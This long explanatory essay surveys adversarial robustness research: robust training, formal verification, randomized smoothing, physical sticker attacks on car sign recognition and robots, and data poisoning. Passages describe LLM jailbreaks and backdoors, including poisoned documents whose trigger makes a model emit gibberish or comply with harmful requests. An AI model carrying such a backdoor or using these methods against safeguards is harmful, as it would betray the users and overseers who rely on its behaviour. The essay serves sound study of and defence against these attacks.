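L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants, of which B and E depend on how realistic the images are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E.

The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, beat it by about one point. The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. This forecast extends the curve to about a billion times the computing used in the best run, so the exact ceiling is not very reliable. It is safer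 to conclude that enlarging the present method is an impractical way to close the gap.

Part of the gap may come from the attacked images themselves. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network and identified only about 64 per cent of them correctly. Assuming they would have recognised every image the network got right, their overall score would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or drawn a different one. On 39 per cent of these, most of the three people made the same mistake as the network. With the invalid images left out, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent and the people's score to 96.46 per cent.

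A budget of 8/255 is therefore not always small enough to preserve the original label on images of 32 by 32 pixels. But three colleagues are too few to estimate the human figure precisely, and that figure also depends on which network the attack targeted. The match between the two figures near 90 per cent could be partly luck.

Robust networks also differ from people in ways that the leaderboard does not measure. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, repeatedly started from random noise and altered it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90 per cent confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions, or dimensions, in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs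 of one class. A class that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, which would explain why a small change can reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had classes with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had far more than real photographs do. This result is a correlation, and the researchers derived the link from dimension to distance only for a simplified case in which each class is an ellipsoid.

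Reznik and colleagues compared robust ImageNet networks with people. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Exactly one of the two networks could match a person's answer on each picture, so the average match rate had to be 50 per cent. Each of the four networks matched about half the time, so none was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's answers 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

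Training on more images can also give networks some resistance, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks used no perturbation budget or gradients, and included noise, overlaid patterned masks and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in weights with a 13.4-point fall. These figures do not separate the two effects, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than their number, since the best model did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as much data. These results do not show how the models would fare against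 an attacker searching for the most damaging small change, which RobustBench measures.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three networks on masked pictures. The networks could then handle masks of new shapes but not masks in new colours. Adversarial training has the same weakness, because it protects mainly against the kind of change the network was trained on.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

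In the table above, the 2018 method lost more than seven points of clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some data no classifier can avoid such a loss. In their construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

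With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, one weak feature alone predicts the label hardly better than a coin toss. But the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to r = 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

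No cleverer classifier can have both scores high. Suppose the strong feature is +1 but the weak ones point to −1. This may be an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong, or an attacked input with label +1 whose strong feature is right. The two look exactly alike, so any classifier that gets the first right gets the second wrong. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate on clean inputs is e, then

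robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × e

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data's true distribution.

This argument may not apply to photographs, because it requires the robust feature to be wrong fairly often, and people recognise dogs and cats very reliably from shapes that a small change does not disturb. If so, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and today's networks may fall short because they were trained on too few examples or are too small. More data should then raise both clean and robust accuracy, and it has. On RobustBench, adding extra training images to one 2020 method, with the same network design, raised clean accuracy from 85.29 to 91.10 per cent and robust accuracy from 57.14 to 65.87 per cent. In Bartoldson and colleagues'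 experiments, a loss that combined clean and attacked performance kept falling as they added images.

The gap in accuracy on clean images has narrowed but not closed. The 2024 leader is about one percentage point less accurate than the much smaller ordinary network in the table, and the best ordinary networks score close to 100 per cent. In its review of defences, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists the loss of accuracy among the main drawbacks of adversarial training, together with poor scaling to large models. The training can also change how evenly errors fall across groups and how much a network reveals about its training data.

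### Is the problem getting harder?

With image classifiers, researchers can at least ask clearly whether any change within r alters the answer. Much of the field has since moved to language models, which power chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this move has made matters worse. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to block.

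Robustness is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers, because "harmful" text has no formal definition, while a misclassified cat is plainly an error. There is also no natural budget for the attack, since an attacker may write any prompt and sometimes even retrain the model. The problem is also harder to solve. Words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are a poor guide to finding attacks, and human experts still find better ones than programs do. A developer therefore cannot easily generate the worst cases to train on, as step 2 of adversarial training requires.

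It is also hard to measure how well a defence works. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and these judges make mistakes. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe. Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers often cannot repeat a test. Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work return to narrow, formal problems, and that researchers state plainly when a paper's purpose is instead to demonstrate real-world weaknesses.

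These arguments show only that progress is hard to measure, and the paper's title makes a stronger claim. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they say this applies to typical attacks and that robustness to worst-case attacks has barely improved.

The best answer to Rando and colleagues is that a company can protect its users without an unbreakable model, by adding filters and other safeguards until harmful answers are rare. They agree that this has clearly helped, but object that such systems are too complex and secret for outsiders to test properly, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable. The company's approach still works for harms that add up with each bad answer, such as abusive text, because fewer bad answers mean less damage. It is much weaker for something like instructions for a biological weapon, where one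 successful attack may be enough.

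## Can a network's robustness be proved?

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Researchers have therefore built programs called verifiers, which search for a mathematical proof that no attack can. A verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to decide whether every input in the region meets the condition. For an image x with correct label y and a budget r, the usual condition is

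f(x + δ) = y for every δ with size(δ) ≤ r

The verifier either proves the condition, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the budget alters the label. The verifier has to derive its proof from the network's weights because there are too many possible inputs to check one by one. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could take only two values, no computer could get through all the combinations.

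### Why exact answers can take so long

A network of rectified linear units computes a piecewise linear function. Each unit is either on, and outputs its total input unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed which units are on, the network is a single linear function, and linear programming quickly finds its smallest and largest output. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so 300 units can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

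Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every such network would also be fast on a large family of famously hard puzzles. Their proof uses one of these puzzles, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses of the form "at least one of these three is true". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

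1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 if none is. A small network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. Asking whether the sum can reach the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a method that solves every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The result concerns the hardest networks, however, and trained ones are often easier.

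### Bounds on a tiny network

Most verifiers start with a quick calculation that may overestimate the range of possible outputs. For example, a network could have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its output is the sum of the two units minus 1. If each input can vary by up to 0.1 from its value at the point (1, 0), then x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1.

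Interval bound methods compute a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. Both hidden units lie between 0.8 and 1.2, which gives output bounds of 0.6 and 1.4. The true range is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.2. The method adds the hidden units' lowest values even though no single input produces both, since the first unit is lowest when x₂ = 0.1 and the second when x₂ = −0.1. It therefore cannot prove that the output always exceeds 0.7, although this is true.

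Linear bounds avoid this by expressing each unit as a formula in the inputs. Here both units are always on, so the output is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1. The x₂ terms cancel, and the output is at least 0.8, which proves the claim.

If a unit could be either on or off, the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For a total z between a negative number l and a positive number u,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

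where α can be any number from 0 to 1, and the verifier picks the value that gives the tightest result. Enlarge the budget in the example from 0.1 to 1. Both totals now range from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75, and the output is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5, which reaches 3.5. Interval bounds give 5, and the true maximum is 3.

To prove that the output never exceeds 3.2, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound:

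1. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or less, the first unit is off. The second is at most 3, so the output is at most 2, and this case is finished.
2. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the first unit is on, but the linear bound is still 3.5. The verifier has to split again.
3. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, the second unit is off and the output is at most 2.
4. If both totals are positive, the output is 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 3.

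Step 1 closed a case without examining the second unit. In a large network, one good bound can close a case in which thousands of units are still undecided, which is why branch and bound can work despite the number of patterns.

### From aircraft advice to photographs

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version of the system stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 rectified linear units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong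 turn to the left or right.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the value its input implies, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

Reluplex took a little over five hours to prove that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It took 11 hours to find an input on which another network's advice contradicted the original table. It ran out of time on the whole of one property, and on four of the 45 networks when checking another. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out an error at an untested input.

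Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that compared 13 verifiers in July 2026. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of about two minutes per question. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent.

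| Networks | Weights per network | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Classifier for small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

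The 94 per cent somewhat overstates the field's progress, since nearly a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence filters. An entrant that used only a standard attack and linear bounds, with no splitting, still settled 46 per cent. A question's difficulty depends on more than the network's size. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. Transformers, the design behind most current large models, multiply internal values together, so linear bounds fit them badly. The contest's transformers have two or three layers and only about 60 per cent clean accuracy. For the traffic signs, every answer the winner gave was a counterexample, and no verifier proved any sign robust.

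A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed verifier did so 94 times. Rounding is one source of error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. This may matter more as AI takes over the programming. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It finished second and settled 3,108 questions with no wrong answers.

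### What certified networks can do today

Networks trained to resist attacks are often hard to verify, so researchers train some networks to make proofs easier. This method, called certified training, lowers the worst loss that interval bounds allow, which pushes the network towards weights that make those bounds tight.

Ladner and colleagues report that the better of two recent networks of this kind had a clean accuracy of 57.19 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255. The leading adversarially trained network has far higher clean accuracy and classifies about twice as many images correctly under the standard attacks at the same r, but its robustness is not proved. Slow verifiers explain little of this difference, because only 1.34 per cent of the images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. More of it comes from the training, which makes the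 network's robustness provable but limits what the network can learn.

With a smaller budget of 2/255, verification time becomes a problem. One network reached 83.54 per cent clean accuracy and 66.04 per cent certified accuracy. A wider version reached 85.37 per cent clean accuracy but only 60.28 per cent certified, with another 14.33 per cent of images undecided. The wider network may well be more robust, but nobody can tell until the verifier has decided those images.

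### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing does not need the network's weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. A program makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the network on all the copies and returns the most common label.

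Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the correct label, and an attacker then moves the image by a Euclidean distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can change only so much. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, at right angles to the attacker's change. The share of correct votes then falls to

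Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. With two classes, the correct label keeps its majority as long as this share stays above one half, which gives a certified radius of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image, this covers every change of up to about 5/255 per pixel value. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius is too small to cover a change of 1/255 to every pixel value, which has a Euclidean size of about 1.5. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the images harder to recognise, so p falls.

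Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if every copy gets the correct label, it takes 688 copies to establish with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99. With σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of 0.75, 10,000 certify 1.60, and 100,000 certify only 1.91. The certificate also has a chance of up to one in 1,000 of being wrong. It applies to the vote and not to the original network, so a car would have to hold the vote while driving. At 30 camera images a second and 100 copies of each, the network would have to run 3,000 times a second.

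With few samples, certified robustness can be well below the robustness measured under attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples per input and found a gap of up to 30 percentage points, which it attributed to the cautious limit. But it developed its attacks on a different model and transferred them, and stronger attacks might have narrowed the gap.

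Other researchers have tried to avoid sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates the effect of the noise by formula. It measures a change to an image by adding up the absolute changes to all its numbers, so a total of 3 is enough to turn one black pixel white. For changes up to that size, the best earlier method it lists has a certified accuracy of 29.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the new method reaches 81.0 per cent while running nearly ten times faster. However, the new method's certificate depends on how good the linear approximation is, so the two percentages do not carry the same guarantee.

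Researchers have also extended smoothing to rotated and shifted images. However, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reports earlier findings that smoothing can shrink the regions a classifier assigns to its classes, which makes accuracy uneven across classes.

### Counting failures instead of ruling them out

For some uses, it may be enough to know that failures are rare. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews work on probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random change leaves the network's answer as it was:

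PR(x, r) = probability that f(x′) = f(x)

Here x′ is drawn at random from a stated distribution within distance r of x. Probabilistic robustness allows some changes to alter the network's answer. Smoothing also uses random noise, but to guarantee that the answer stays the same for every change within a radius.

The simplest way to estimate a network's failure rate is to try random changes and count the errors. If n independent trials produce none, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so showing that fewer than one change in a million fails takes about three million error-free trials. Some researchers reduce the number of trials by searching for errors in stages. They keep the tenth of the random changes that bring the network closest to an error, make new variations of those, and repeat. If it takes six rounds to reach errors, the failure rate is about one in a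 million.

Zhao argues that this is the better measure for most safety claims. Safety standards for aircraft or power plants set a tolerable rate of failure, per hour or per use, and don't require failure to be impossible. A worst-case proof fails if there is a single adversarial example among billions of harmless changes, even if nobody would ever meet it by accident. Zhao accepts that the worst case is the right measure against an attacker.

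The two measures can give opposite results. A tiny designed change reversed the answer of the linear pedestrian classifier described earlier, but random changes of the same size hardly moved its score. Random sampling would never find a failure in that classifier, although an attacker could produce one in a single step. A low random failure rate therefore doesn't show that a system is safe when someone might print a pattern on a jacket to fool it.

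For fog and dirty lenses, Zhao's argument is convincing only if the random changes resemble real ones. Of the 15 studies in Zhao's table of estimation methods, 12 add numerical noise and only two use changes such as rotation. Fog alters neighbouring pixels together and persists across many images, so a failure rate measured with independent noise may be a poor estimate of the failure rate in fog. Zhao wants the distribution of changes to match the system's operating conditions, but notes that the field still lacks a standard benchmark and a complete worked example that uses such an estimate to assess the safety of a whole system.

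### Writing down what the network should do

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. Writing properties for ACAS Xu was feasible because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but one property was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated it, but this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks were meant to favour repeating their previous advice. Proving that the advice is consistent also does not prove that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that proof for later work.

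The difficulty is far greater with a camera, because nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in this image" as a formula about pixels. Verifiers usually take a photograph that a person has labelled and try to prove instead that the label stays the same for nearby images. The proof does not cover photographs outside that neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues also described a global version, in which any two similar inputs must give similar outputs, but they could prove it only for small networks. Even the global version does not guarantee correct labels, since a network that labels every image "empty road" would satisfy it.

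Some of the contest's questions come closer to real conditions. One set tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves, but only by tiny distances, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can then check a whole range of distances and surroundings by varying five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Such a proof covers only the images that the first network can generate. Showing that these include every image a real camera will produce would require the description of the world that engineers do not have.

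## Do attacks work on real vehicles, robots and training data?

An attacker at the roadside can only change objects in front of a car's camera, not the pixel values in its image, and she does not control the distances or angles from which the camera photographs them. Attackers who tamper with training data have to act months before anyone uses the network.

### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulties of fooling a classifier by putting a pattern on a real road sign. The pattern must work from different distances and angles and in changing light. It must fit on the sign, because the background changes as the car moves. Changing each pixel by 1/255 is often enough to fool a classifier when the image is altered digitally, but a camera may not register such a small change,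 and printers reproduce colours inexactly. The researchers therefore looked for a single visible pattern that people would take for graffiti and that worked on average over many photographs of the sign.

Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. Their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, and the classifier gave the same label in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled. But they had built the classifier, knew its weights and cut the sign out of every image by hand. With rougher cropping, the classifier chose "Speed Limit 45" only 70 per cent of the time, although it still misclassified the sign 90 per cent of the time.

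A car also has to find the sign in the scene, which is the job of a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the stop-sign attacks failed against detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon developed an improved version that did fool one. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the sign.

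### Tests on commercial cars

These experiments used research models, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They name five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but do not reveal which four they used because of an agreement with the manufacturers.

The researchers tested only attacks that hide a sign from the car. They did not have the weights of the carmakers' models, so they designed stickers to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove each car at 5 miles an hour towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits, giving five functions to attack. Testing three published attacks, each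 built on two detectors, against these five functions gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times.

| Attack | Success first reported on systems it was not built for | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign stickers, 2018 version | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| A 2019 attack | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| A 2022 attack | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which involved the same car, they hid the stop sign on every run. No stickers affected that car's speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

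A vulnerable model does not always make the car vulnerable. The 2022 attack had the best record on other systems, including one commercial car, but it failed on all four tested here. Conversely, the 2018 attack had rarely transferred between research models, but one version of it worked every time on a popular car. Nobody could have predicted either result from tests on the models alone, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why that one function in the popular car was so vulnerable.

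Three runs are few, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but this estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Why it is easier to fake a sign than to hide one

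Wang and colleagues found that most of the failures probably occurred because three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds. In the test, they parked each car, put a sign in view for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still displayed the sign correctly.

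Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once:

chance of hiding = xᵐ

chance of faking = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3 per cent and the chance of faking one is about 97 per cent.

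Most earlier papers reported the average success over all frames, which conceals this difference. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second averages 50 per cent, but it will never hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory. Wang and colleagues recalculated the three attacks' success rates on the research models they were designed for, with the attacker knowing all the weights. The rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent for the 2018 attack, from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent for the 2019 attack, and from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent for the 2022 attack. The 2019 paper also included a method for faking signs, which had looked about a third as effective as its hiding method but succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time under the new calculation.

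Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack. The formulas also treat the m chances as independent, but a sticker that works in one frame probably works in the next, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formula implies. The researchers did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the claim that faking is easier comes only from the model.

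If the claim is right, a defence against attacks that fake signs has to work every time, while a defence against attacks that hide real ones needs to work only once during the approach. A false stop sign could make a car brake suddenly in traffic. Checking the camera against a map might catch many fakes, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence in websites or manuals that 12 of the 13 large brands offering sign recognition use anything besides the camera for it.

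### Newer attacks on cars and robots

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look harmless to people but that recognition models mistake for real signs. The patterns succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time on average in physical tests that varied the distance, angle, lighting and type of sign.

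An attacker can use black and white stripes to make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A system with two cameras works out depth by matching points between the two images, and a point in a repeated pattern has several plausible matches. The stripes are much simpler than the stop-sign stickers, and a striped wall or fence might cause a similar error without an attacker.

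Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, which are single networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output the robot's movements. An error in the output therefore directly changes how the robot moves, whereas when a car misreads a sign, other software still determines whether it brakes.

Attacks on these models have quickly become more practical. Earlier ones often needed access to the model's weights or used patches that looked artificial. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated natural-looking patches that misled robots in simulation and in the real world, and one version needed to observe only the model's actions. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a single attack that works across models with different internal designs, and also tests it on real robots. These results come from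 robots, so they do not show how a car steered by such a model would behave.

There is some progress on defence. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applied adversarial training to the part of one open model that processes images. The model became more resistant to the paper's own attack and to some earlier patches, but all of these attacks existed before the defence.

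### Backdoors

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses a network already has. An attacker who can influence training can create a new one, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger, such as a small pattern, and a wrong answer the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoor into a detector for American traffic signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training data. They made three networks this way, with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers. Each network classified more than 90 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network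 labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed these networks. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for an honestly trained network. The bomb version was 12 percentage points less accurate than the honestly trained network on unmarked speed-limit signs, which could have hinted at the attack. But a customer who has paid someone else to train a network usually has no honestly trained version to compare it with.

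Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when another firm adapts the network. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored network built for American road signs, using clean Swedish signs. On signs without the trigger, the retrained network was 74.9 per cent accurate, compared with 72.7 per cent for a network adapted from one without a backdoor, so the firm that did the retraining would have had no reason to suspect a problem. With the trigger present, accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, which shows that the backdoor was weaker but had survived.

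The robustness proofs described earlier do not solve this problem, because they usually cover small changes to a clean image, and a Post-it note is a large change. Robots face the same threat. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) cites BadVLA, a 2025 backdoor attack on vision-language-action models.

### How much bad data is enough?

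Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process. An attacker who can only plant text on public websites has much less control, and many researchers thought the size of modern training sets would dilute what she planted. They usually assumed she had to supply a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely changes as models and their training sets grow. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, each containing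 a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the training text, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models may not need more poisoned documents because they learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

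The number of bad examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues retrained finished models. In one experiment, a trigger made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial chatbot, let alone a car. Printing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the study did not cover networks that process camera images.

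Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It argues that attackers have always found it harder to get their chosen text into a training set than to write enough of it. These arguments are reassuring only if defenders can recognise the bad documents. Filtering out 250 pages of gibberish seems feasible, but subtler examples would be harder to find. Souly and colleagues say that more work is needed on both filtering data and detecting backdoors in finished models.

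### How realistic is the threat?

Many practitioners doubt that anyone will bother with attacks like these. In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) cite a small industry survey in which one comment was "This looks futuristic". They add that attacks needing full knowledge of a model are mostly impractical, because companies protect their models with ordinary security measures. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a public list of supposedly real cases. Academics had staged some without malice. Others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, or could have been handled by security measures outside machine learning.

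The best-known version of this view is that real attackers don't compute gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that a team from industry and academia looked for an attacker who did and could not find one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection. Attackers also have simpler methods on the road, such as taking down a stop sign so that cars don't stop.

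But attackers may not need gradients, so finding none who compute them doesn't show that there are no attackers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers could find inputs that evade a detector by trial and error. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), based on tests of deployed products, found that adversarial examples are only one of an attacker's options.

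The lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that people would notice an attack. If a sticker fooled many cars, it would affect one after another at the same junction, and somebody would probably investigate. But if it fooled only one car model, like the stickers in Wang and colleagues' test, people could mistake it for graffiti and blame the car's error on an inattentive driver. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, so years without an incident are almost no evidence that a network doesn't have one.

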